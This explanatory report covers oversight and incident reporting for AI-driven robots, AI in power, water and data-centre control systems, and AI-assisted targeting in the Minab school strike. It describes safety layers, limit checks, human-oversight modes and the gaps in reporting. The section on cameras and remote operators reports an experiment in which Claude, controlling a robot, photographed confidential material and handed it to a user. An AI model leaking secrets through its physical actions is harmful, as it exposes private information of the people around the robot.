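Newer robots run on general models that take an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and work out the movements themselves. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a common way to build such a model. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, and use some of the rarest tokens in its vocabulary to represent movements. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot remotely, paired with the camera images and the instruction for each task. Developers can teach the robot a new task with more recordings, without programming the movements.

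A general-purpose robot has no single correct path to compare its movements with, and it often fails. Published research typically reports success rates of 80% to 90% in controlled tests, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. At 90%, a robot that attempts 30 tasks a day fails at three of them, usually by freezing or dropping a sock. Monitoring has to pick out the rare dangerous failure. The institute expects developers to fix the frequent failures, because nobody would buy the robots otherwise. It worries more about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use.

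Developers also have good reason to run the model on the robot, since a slow or broken connection could leave the robot stuck halfway through a movement. If they do, the maker has only the data the robot sends back.

### How many robots are in use

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use (IFR press release in LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). An IFR official said many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). By comparison, factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation (IFR, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The research firm Interact Analysis put 2025 production of humanoids of all kinds at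 over 20,000, with only about 10% in real-world use (Wiley Industry News, *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly*, 2026).

Humanoid robot shipments have grown fast in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But counts vary widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one firm, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report's count of over 40,000 for China alone.

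These differences affect any estimate of safety. If humanoids had seriously injured 20 people in that half-year, the rate would be about one injury per 1,000 robots by the lowest count and one per 2,000 by the highest. Even an exact count of shipments would be a poor measure of exposure, because it would include any robots sitting unused. Operating hours near people would be a better measure, but none of these counts includes them.

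More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and education, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% guided visitors or shoppers, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter. If a robot injured a shopper in a US store, the injury might not be reported to OSHA, which protects employees, or to the agency that oversees household products, since the shopper would not own the robot.

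General models also run machines that no humanoid count includes. Amazon has one running on 500 robots, HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026.

### A safety check with the same blind spot

Developers can add a safety layer that checks each movement the action model proposes before the motors carry it out. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* points out that this layer can miss the same hazards as the model if both rely on the same camera. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to move forward, and a pallet hides a worker from its camera. The action model finds a clear path, and the safety layer finds the same clear path and approves the movement.

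The chance that both miss the worker is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(safety layer misses, given that the model has missed).

Suppose the model misses one person in 1,000, and the safety layer misses one in 100 when its view is clear. If the two make unrelated errors, both miss one person in 100,000. But if half of the model's misses happen because something blocks the camera, the safety layer also misses everyone in that half. The second probability rises from 0.01 to

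0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505,

and both now miss about one person in 2,000. The safety layer appeared to make the robot 100 times safer, but it has only made it twice as safe.

The problem can also be hard to see in the log, which shows that two systems classified the path as clear. If the worker steps back in time, nothing marks the event as a near miss.

A laser scanner on the opposite wall or a pressure mat in the aisle could detect the worker. A second camera beside the first would not help, because the pallet would block both. Stanford Law School also suggests that robots behave cautiously when something blocks their view, or that the operator physically restrict the workspace, for example by keeping pallets away from the robot's route. An independent sensor also helps with monitoring, because every time it stops a robot whose camera showed a clear path, the operator gets a record of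 a no-harm failure and a good clue to its cause.

### Limits on speed and force, and how to stop

Speed and force limits reduce the harm when the sensors miss someone. A moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 150-pound (68-kilogram) robot has about 77 joules at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, but less than 9 joules at a third of that speed. Limiting the force in its joints makes a blow from an arm less harmful, though it also limits what the robot can lift. Neither limit helps much if the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

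An industrial arm is usually safe once someone cuts its power, because it is bolted to the floor and brakes can hold its joints. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. As Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains, cutting their power can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If the 68-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

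68 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 530 joules,

about seven times the energy it had while walking.

In a safer stop, the robot stops walking, puts down its load, crouches or sits, and only then turns off its motors. This takes a few seconds and requires a working computer, which may be the part that has failed, so the robot needs a simpler backup controller that can also do this. The industry has been slow to solve this problem. Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button" that stops a robot, Tech Briefs reported.

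### A workplace injury

Suppose a humanoid robot in a US warehouse turns around with a crate and breaks a worker's forearm. The employer's obligations depend on how severe the injury is. The last two rows of the table apply to injuries at home.

| What happened | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker dies | Employer | Report to OSHA | 8 hours |
| A hospital admits a worker for treatment, or a worker suffers an amputation or loses an eye | Employer | Report to OSHA | 24 hours |
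| A worker needs more than first aid | Employer | Record it in the company's injury log | 7 days |
| A robot narrowly misses a worker | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| A company has information suggesting that a consumer product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Report to the CPSC | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
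| A product injures someone at home | The family | Nothing, though it may report | None |

Doctors usually treat a broken forearm without admitting the patient, so the employer only has to record the injury in its log. Large employers in more dangerous industries also send OSHA the details of such cases, but only once a year, by early March. An injury in January could take 14 months to reach the agency.

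If the hospital does admit the worker, OSHA learns of the injury within a day, far sooner than the FDA or NHTSA would learn of a comparable one. But the employer only has to give a brief description, such as "robot struck employee with crate". It doesn't have to state whether a general model was in control, which software version was running, or whether a person was operating the robot remotely. The official record therefore leaves out the role of AI unless an inspector asks about it. Even then, the employer may not know the answers, because the manufacturer has the telemetry.

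When a robot injures someone in a warehouse, OSHA can make the employer fix the hazard there, but it regulates employers and can't recall the robot. The CPSC can seek a recall, but only of consumer products. The employer has no general duty to tell the manufacturer about the injury, and the manufacturer has no general duty to tell OSHA, so another warehouse running the same software might not find out about the hazard until the robot injures someone there.

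### An injury at home

Suppose a similar robot falls onto a child in a living room. The parents take the child to hospital but have no duty to report the accident. The manufacturer must report only if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the robot is defective or unreasonably dangerous. It may not know about the fall. Even if it does, a single fall is weak evidence of a defect when the robot crosses the same floor safely the next day.

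The CPSC does have a source of information that doesn't depend on manufacturers. It collects records of product injuries from emergency departments at a sample of about 100 US hospitals. This works well for ladders and bicycles, which injure many thousands of people, but badly for a new product. If the sample covers about 2% of emergency visits, the chance that it includes at least one of n injuries is

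1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance of seeing at least one case is only 18% after ten injuries and doesn't reach 50% until there have been 35. That case might appear as "robot fell on child", which could describe a model's mistake, a worn joint, an error by a remote operator or a child pulling the robot's arm.

### What the two agencies can do

Ingold (2026) argues in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that the CPSC's rules assume products stay largely the same after they leave the factory. The agency has acknowledged that the hazards of products that learn after purchase are hard to predict. It has held forums on AI products and plans to use AI to detect hazards, but by March 2026 it had not finalised a mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. OSHA has no specific standard for robots either.

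Both agencies are also short-staffed. In recent years, OSHA and its state partners have had about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million workers, or one for every 70,000. The CPSC is supposed to have five commissioners, but President Trump dismissed three in May 2025 and another left that August, leaving one. These figures don't show how many staff could examine a robot's software, the expertise an investigation would need most.

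Ingold proposes a reporting system that would also cover near misses, privacy violations and unexpected autonomous behaviour, and says it is unclear which agency should receive such reports under current law. That is true of near misses and unexpected behaviour, but less so of serious injuries, since a workplace death goes to OSHA and a dangerous household product to the CPSC. The agencies could learn much more about those cases by adding a few questions to the reports they already receive: who or what was controlling the robot, which software version it was running, and whether the manufacturer knows.

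### Perlo and colleagues on gaps in the law

Perlo and colleagues surveyed the risks of AI systems with bodies and the laws that might apply to them in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | An attacker tricks a robot into hitting someone; a robot puts a full glass on a tilted table | The most developed, especially for cars, drones and machinery |
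| Informational | A robot films people without consent or tells them falsehoods | Mainly EU and UK data protection law, and the EU AI Act |
| Economic | People lose their jobs; wealth and power become concentrated among robot owners | Very limited |
| Social | A robot discriminates; nobody knows who is liable; people become too attached | Few laws, and some voluntary standards |

The three jurisdictions have focused most on vehicles. British law makes a designated company responsible for a car while it drives itself. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car is strictly liable for injuries. A proposed US programme would require approved companies to share details of how they develop and operate their automated cars.

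The EU's Machinery Regulation is the most important law in the survey for robots in general. It requires manufacturers to test machines for safety and forbids machines to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That rule suits a welding arm but is hard to apply to a robot marketed as able to do almost any task in any room.

Perlo and colleagues found that governments lacked good ways to certify such robots and had few benchmarks for testing them. They also found that rules on monitoring after release were vague, and could not establish whether users, governments or private bodies were supposed to do it. They recommend more safety research, mandatory certification before deployment, and industry standards that include on-board recorders. They also call for clearer liability and for plans to deal with job losses and other social effects.

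Most of these measures apply before a robot is used. Certification could keep a badly designed robot off the market, but it would not reveal that a later update had made a certified robot turn too fast while carrying a crate. The recorders would help detect that problem if somebody had a duty to read them.

### Can existing law be adapted?

Some of these gaps may need only amendments to existing rules. The survey recommends that governments build on the rules for robots, cars and software. Ingold points to the FDA's change control plans as a model for robots whose software changes after sale. The warehouse case also suggests that amendments could be enough, because OSHA already has short deadlines and the authority to investigate, and mainly lacks a few facts about the robot.

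Existing law is harder to adapt where it assumes one manufacturer and a finished product. One company may supply the robot's body, another its model and a third the safety system, and any of them may send out an update. MLex (2026) reported that industry and academic speakers at a summit in Singapore in May 2026 described the same problem and favoured continuous testing and monitoring over certification alone. Grab, which is testing delivery robots there, said it tries out a few before deploying hundreds and watches them for unexpected failures.

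Stanford Law School recommends that the companies specify in their contracts who keeps the evidence, who announces updates and who can suspend the robot, while the organisation using it remains clearly responsible. This requires no new legislation, but contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and a family buying a home robot can't realistically negotiate one.

### Standards for robots that balance

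Technical standards could supply much of the detail. They give designers and inspectors a shared definition of a safe robot, and courts may consult them after an accident. But existing standards leave out balancing robots in factories and warehouses. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

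ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard is now a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on. The draft covers only workplaces with no public access or restricted public access, which leaves out the shops and theme parks where humanoid use is growing fastest. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator fully controls.

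Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, but CEN, the European standards body, still lists its version, *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), as unpublished. Ingold thinks the 2025 update doesn't address robots run by general models. Another ISO project would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it is only a working draft.

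Engineers also need agreed ways to test falls. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* reports that a study group at the engineering association IEEE spent 18 months looking for gaps in the standards and called for new tests of stability and of how humanoids fall. Such tests would let buyers compare robots, but they wouldn't show how often a robot falls in a real kitchen, and voluntary standards can't oblige anyone to report those falls.

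### Cameras and remote operators in the home

NEO, a humanoid for the home made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, was on sale for about $20,000 in October 2026, but a person in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The operator can use the robot's body and cameras. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. NEO's operator has much closer control than Waymo's remote staff, who advise the car but don't drive it.

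The operator can also hear what is happening in the room, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, so a family may have a stranger watching and listening while their children play. 1X also wants the recordings. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said the company can't improve the product without customers' data.

Owners of 1X's robot can use an app to choose when an operator may take over and to mark rooms that the robot may not enter under remote control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The company also promises to blur people's faces. These protections are useful, but they depend on the company's software working and on nobody breaking into it. Børnich acknowledged the risk of a security breach, The Jerusalem Post reported.

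Visitors can't use the app, but some privacy laws protect them too. Ingold notes that Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, and that federal rules require a parent's consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13. A robot can't reliably tell a 12-year-old visitor from an adult, and it may record the child before anyone asks for consent.

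When a model replaces a robot's human operator, a stranger no longer watches through the camera, but the camera can still expose private information. In an experiment that the Physical AI Safety Institute describes, Sharrock and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude control a robot. Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave the pictures to the user who had asked for them, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

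One advantage of remote operation for monitoring is that the operator may be the only person outside the household who sees a fall or a burn, and can report it at once. An owner who blocks remote access gains privacy but loses this outside observer. A simple log of who or what was controlling the robot at each moment would preserve some of the evidence without storing video. After an injury, the family could use the log to show whether a person or the model was moving the arm.

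## AI in power, water and other industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run power grids, waterworks, factories and the cooling plants of data centres. Some of their failures become known much faster than an injury from a home robot, because blackouts are obvious and a US utility must report a large one to the government within an hour. But the official forms have no question about AI, so a regulator could hear about a blackout almost at once and never learn that a model's bad advice helped cause it.

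### Sensors, set points and interlocks

In a hypothetical waterworks, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water leaving the plant. A controller (a small, rugged computer) compares the reading with a set point, which is the value it has to maintain, such as 1 milligram per litre. When the reading falls to 0.8, the controller speeds up the dosing pump, and when it rises to 1.2, the controller slows the pump. Operators watch the readings on a control-room screen and adjust the set point when conditions change, for example after heavy rain muddies the river.

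An interlock is a separate safety device that acts regardless of what the control software commands. At a waterworks, an interlock might cut power to the chlorine dosing pump when a second sensor reads 3 milligrams per litre. If an AI model mistakenly raised the chlorine set point to 10, the interlock would stop the pump before the water reached that level. But if the model lowered the set point to 0.1, bacteria could survive in the pipes, and this interlock would do nothing. Protection against too little chlorine is harder to design, because shutting off a town's water would leave hospitals and fire hydrants without water.

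Engineers call industrial control systems operational technology. The main guidance on using AI in these systems comes from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners abroad. According to their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), some modern controllers already run small predictive models, and larger models analyse data from a whole plant to predict faults or advise operators. Language models mostly run on the company's business network, where they may work on data copied from the plant.

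### Forecasts, advice and direct control

AI can affect a plant in three ways: by forecasting something, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity; by recommending an action, which an operator accepts or rejects; or by changing a setting itself. In practice, the first two can work much like the third. A forecast takes effect without anyone's approval if other software uses it to schedule generators, and an operator who accepts every recommendation within seconds adds little protection.

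The best-documented uses of AI in the power industry are forecasting and advising operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes forecasting models and tools that give operators real-time recommendations. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from an international association of grid engineers, lists similar uses in forecasting, maintenance planning and control rooms. Neither document reports how many companies have adopted each use.

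The best figures for 2026 come from data centres, whose cooling plants are also industrial control systems. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 613 operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI system to make. Of these operators, 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, and 65% would let it handle predictive maintenance. Only 31% would let it control equipment, for example by choosing set points within fixed limits, and 16% would let it change equipment configurations. 9% would allow no AI at all, up from 6% a year earlier.

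These answers measure willingness, and actual use of direct control is probably lower. Donnellan and colleagues report that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those that do keep their results private for fear of helping competitors. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that use is growing, at least in cooling. For power and water, the evidence supports only a rough ranking, in which forecasts and advice are well established and direct control is much rarer.

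### What the December 2025 guidance asks of operators

Nine agencies from seven countries issued the guidance on December 3, 2025. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

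The agencies ask operators to list every AI component in a plant and everything that depends on it, and to log each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps. One of their most useful recommendations for investigators is to give the AI its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and ordinary programs. If the log of the invented waterworks shows only that somebody's account lowered the chlorine set point at 2:14 a.m., an investigator may blame the night operator for a change the model made.

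Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, then move to a more realistic set-up with real hardware, and only then to the live plant. Operators should keep checking the model afterward, because it can become less accurate when the plant's process changes. They should also define safe limits and a threshold at which the plant returns to control without AI. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system over designs that give the AI system access to the network, so that a hacker who breaks into the AI can't use it to reach the pumps.

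The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Staff also need to stay able to run the plant by hand. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises the same concern about data centres as newer models take on more operational decisions.

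Another recommendation concerns false alarms. Operators should compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, of which five will fail next month. A model flags 90% of the failing pumps and 5% of the healthy ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

(0.9 × 5) ÷ (0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 995) ≈ 8%,

or about one in twelve. The model is fairly accurate, but a crew that inspects eleven healthy pumps for every bad one may stop taking the alarms seriously.

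The agencies also want operators' contracts to require suppliers to disclose AI features, let the operator switch them off, and notify the operator of any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or act wrongly. Such a notice could warn every plant that uses the same product after one of them has a problem. Warehouses have no comparable protection against buying a robot that has already proved faulty at another site.

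The agencies' guidance states that it imposes no requirements, so a utility can ignore it without breaking any rule. Its worked example of monitoring covers a maintenance model that can only read plant data. It has no equally detailed example for AI that changes settings, where the danger is greatest. It encourages companies to share information about AI cybersecurity incidents, but not to report a model's bad decisions to a public authority when no such incident is involved. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body, has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control. Clear limits of that kind would be easier for regulators to turn into rules than the agencies' general principles.

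### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres are the best-documented example of AI moving from advice to direct control. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the results of the first version, which only made recommendations. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that following its advice took too much effort, and asked whether it could make the changes itself.

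*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls data centre cooling autonomously. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints.

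Suppose operators have set a lower limit of 7°C for the chilled water, and the model selects 6°C. The AI system in the cloud checks the action against the operators' limits and rejects it. If a software error let the action through, the data centre's own control system would check it against a separate set of limits before changing anything. When the AI breaks a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough that equipment doesn't change speed suddenly. Operators can also switch off AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules.

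The second check is valuable because it runs on site and doesn't depend on the model. But both checks test only whether an action is within limits. If 7°C is allowed but wrong for that afternoon, perhaps because a faulty sensor gave the model a bad reading, it will pass both. Operators may not notice either, because the system sometimes does surprising things that turn out well, so an unfamiliar action is a poor sign of a fault. One operator was impressed when the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy.

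Google chose narrow limits at first and accepted smaller savings. Savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, and the company planned to widen the limits later. Anyone monitoring such a system should treat each widening like a software update, because the earlier safety record was set under stricter limits. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the checks rejected an action or how often the plant returned to ordinary control.

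Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind later worked with the building-management firm Trane to try a similar approach in other companies' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Trial and error in an occupied building is expensive and unsafe, so the team trained the model on existing data instead.

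These experiments set limits on both actions and results. The software can guarantee a limit on an action, such as never setting the water temperature below 6°C. It can only predict whether it will meet a limit on a result, such as keeping a room below 24°C for the next hour, because the result also depends on the weather and on how many people walk in. Limits on results most need independent sensors and someone to watch them.

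Little public evidence has appeared since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The Uptime Institute noted in August 2026 that Google's 2016 figure was still the industry's best-known benchmark, and that the savings companies report are often hard to compare.

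### Matching human oversight to the task

Google's operators went from approving every action to supervising a system that acts on its own. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) places these arrangements among four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds |
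| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large-scale failures and disasters |

They then match the modes to sectors. For energy, they recommend supervision or approval, with people in command during a large outage. For water, supervision is enough for routine inspection, but a person should approve actions that affect safety or continuity of supply. For hospitals, approval is the default. Robots in space can mostly run by themselves, since nobody is there to intervene.

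Sharma and Pursiainen's argument is conceptual. They collected no new data and did not test whether people catch more errors in some modes than in others. Most of their sector examples are robots that inspect pipes, towers and cables, so they offer limited guidance on who should control a dosing pump.

The task matters more than the sector. The two authors partly acknowledge this when they say that one system may need several modes at once. Some grid events leave no time for human approval. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its most serious level of alert about data centres and other large computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events more than 1,000 megawatts of demand had disappeared within seconds, faster than conventional operators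 can respond. The computers were using power from the grid, not controlling it, but any automatic response would have to be equally fast.

Approval also takes a lot of operator time. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. Google combined three of the modes: people set the limits, software checked each action, and operators supervised the whole system. If someone reviews the limits and the rejected actions, this seems better than requiring approvals that tired staff would soon give without looking.

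### Reporting a blackout

Suppose that on a hot evening, an AI tool advises a control-room operator at a large US utility to take a power line out of service. The operator agrees. A neighbouring line overloads, protective equipment disconnects it, and customers using 350 megawatts lose power for 40 minutes.

| Deadline | What happens | Where the AI's role could appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The utility alerts the Department of Energy, because it lost at least 300 megawatts for at least 15 minutes | A box for the cause, or a comment |
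| 24 hours, or the end of the next business day if later | The utility reports to NERC, which accepts a copy of the federal form | An optional description on NERC's own form |
| 72 hours | The utility sends the Department of Energy a final report | A written account of the incident |
| None | The utility may join a deeper analysis | The findings, if someone looks for it |

The U.S. Department of Energy's form, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, lists causes such as equipment failure, weather, a cyber event, "Operator action(s)" and "Other", but none that mentions AI or automated advice. The utility in the example could truthfully tick "Operator action(s)", which would attribute the event to the person who accepted the advice. If the AI itself had switched off the line, the closest option might be "Other".

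The written account could explain the cause, which the instructions ask for "as appropriate". But a utility may not know within three days of a blackout that the advice was wrong. The public may also never see the account, because the department withholds confidential business information and sensitive details about the grid.

The other route is no more specific, because the form in NERC's *Event Reporting*, a standard that federal regulators approved in 2018, has no field for the cause. The standard leaves further data collection to a separate analysis programme. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, says "we encourage participation" in that programme on its web page *Event Analysis & Reporting*. Engineers in the programme could discover the AI's role, but they would first have to suspect it.

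If the utility keeps the logs that CISA recommends, it would have most of the evidence: the recommendation, the readings behind it and the time the operator accepted it. The supplier may be the only one who knows which version of the model was running and whether other utilities have had the same problem. If the operator had spotted the mistake and refused the advice, the failure would have caused no harm, and the Department of Energy would not have learned of it.

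Officials could easily fix part of this by adding a question to the form on whether an AI system had recommended or taken an action before the disturbance. The department has to renew the form anyway, because its current approval expires on May 31, 2027. The question would add little to the 1.8 hours that the department allows for each report. The last revision added more detailed causes and a new duty to report sudden large losses from sources such as solar farms and batteries, according to the American Public Power Association. The European Union has instead set a two-day deadline for reporting AI incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

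### Contaminated water and overheated servers

Under US drinking-water rules, what a utility must report depends on what is in the water. If the model at the invented waterworks let chlorine fall too low and tests confirmed E. coli, the utility would have to warn its customers and consult its regulator within 24 hours. The warning must describe the contamination, the people at risk and what the utility is doing about it, but federal rules don't require it to give the cause. A detailed assessment of the water system must follow within 30 days. The assessment gives regulators a better chance of finding a bad set point than the electricity form does, though the assessor would still have to ask who or what had chosen it.

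Data centres have no general duty to report a cooling failure to a US federal agency, and the public mostly learns about the causes of outages from voluntary surveys. In the Uptime Institute's survey, 85 operators named the main cause of their latest serious outage from a list that included power, cooling, networks and cybersecurity, but not AI. If an AI model let the cooling water get too warm and servers shut down, the operator would probably answer "cooling". Donnellan and colleagues, who reported the survey, warn that outages often have several causes and the root cause can be hard to isolate.

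### The missing incident record

No US agency publishes a list of infrastructure failures in which AI played a part, and current reporting forms don't collect the information needed to compile one. Direct control by AI still seems rare, and a failure smaller than a major blackout has almost no chance of being reported as involving AI. Public reports could stay at zero even if these systems often failed, so the absence of known accidents is weak evidence of safety.

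The absence of known cases is some evidence that AI systems have not caused the largest disasters. Engineers and officials spend months investigating a major blackout and usually publish their findings, so an AI system that had plainly caused one would probably be known by now. The absence provides very little evidence about whether a model is wearing out pumps early or nearly overloading a power line twice a month.

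Operators could supply better evidence without waiting for an accident. A system on a five-minute cycle makes about 105,000 decisions a year at each site. If operators published how many of those decisions the local safety check rejected, and how often staff took back control, outsiders would learn more than they could from several years without a reported failure.

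## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were choosing targets with help from the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from the US company Palantir, but the public evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike. The Pentagon has been much slower to explain the strike than US investigators usually are to explain a major blackout. O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 26, 2026) that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

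### The school and the missile

The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent.

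The evidence that the missile was American is strong. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by March 5 an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". But his administration had not directly accepted blame by September, according to the Associated Press report in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

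That month, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that US forces targeted the school building itself and acted recklessly. The State Department said the report was not credible, and US officials have described the strike as an accident. In both accounts, planners chose the building that the missile hit and failed to establish that it was a school. The accounts differ mainly on whether that failure was a mistake or a crime.

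### Old data and ignored warnings

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it sent the data to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings who were cited by the Times.

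The Los Angeles Times reported that the error survived even though an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises that investigation. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

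CNN's sources instead said that the target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, but that staff had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Both accounts could be true, but the problems they describe need different remedies. Linking the two databases would have helped with the analyst's lost note, but not with staff who saw a warning and dismissed it.

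A small calculation shows how old data produces errors. Suppose that each year, one in 200 buildings on a list of military targets passes into civilian use. If nobody has checked the list for seven years, the share of wrong entries is

1 − 0.995⁷ ≈ 3.4%,

or about 34 in 1,000. If analysts had checked every entry within the past year, there would be at most about five. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies current practice can speed up this type of error.

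### From sensor data to a commander's decision

Maven combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

In general, such a system starts with satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written intelligence. Software detects objects such as vehicles or launchers, then matches them by place and time with reports and database entries. It shows labelled candidate targets on a map and may rank them or suggest a missile that could reach them. A language model may also summarise the documents behind a candidate. Analysts then check the intelligence, while lawyers and weapons specialists assess the danger to civilians. A commander approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information.

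Details can get lost as information passes from one person or system to the next. An analyst who sees "naval facility" beside a point on a map may not know that the label is based on a photograph from 2019. If a language model then writes a fluent summary of the file and leaves out the date, the commander has even less reason to ask how old the evidence is.

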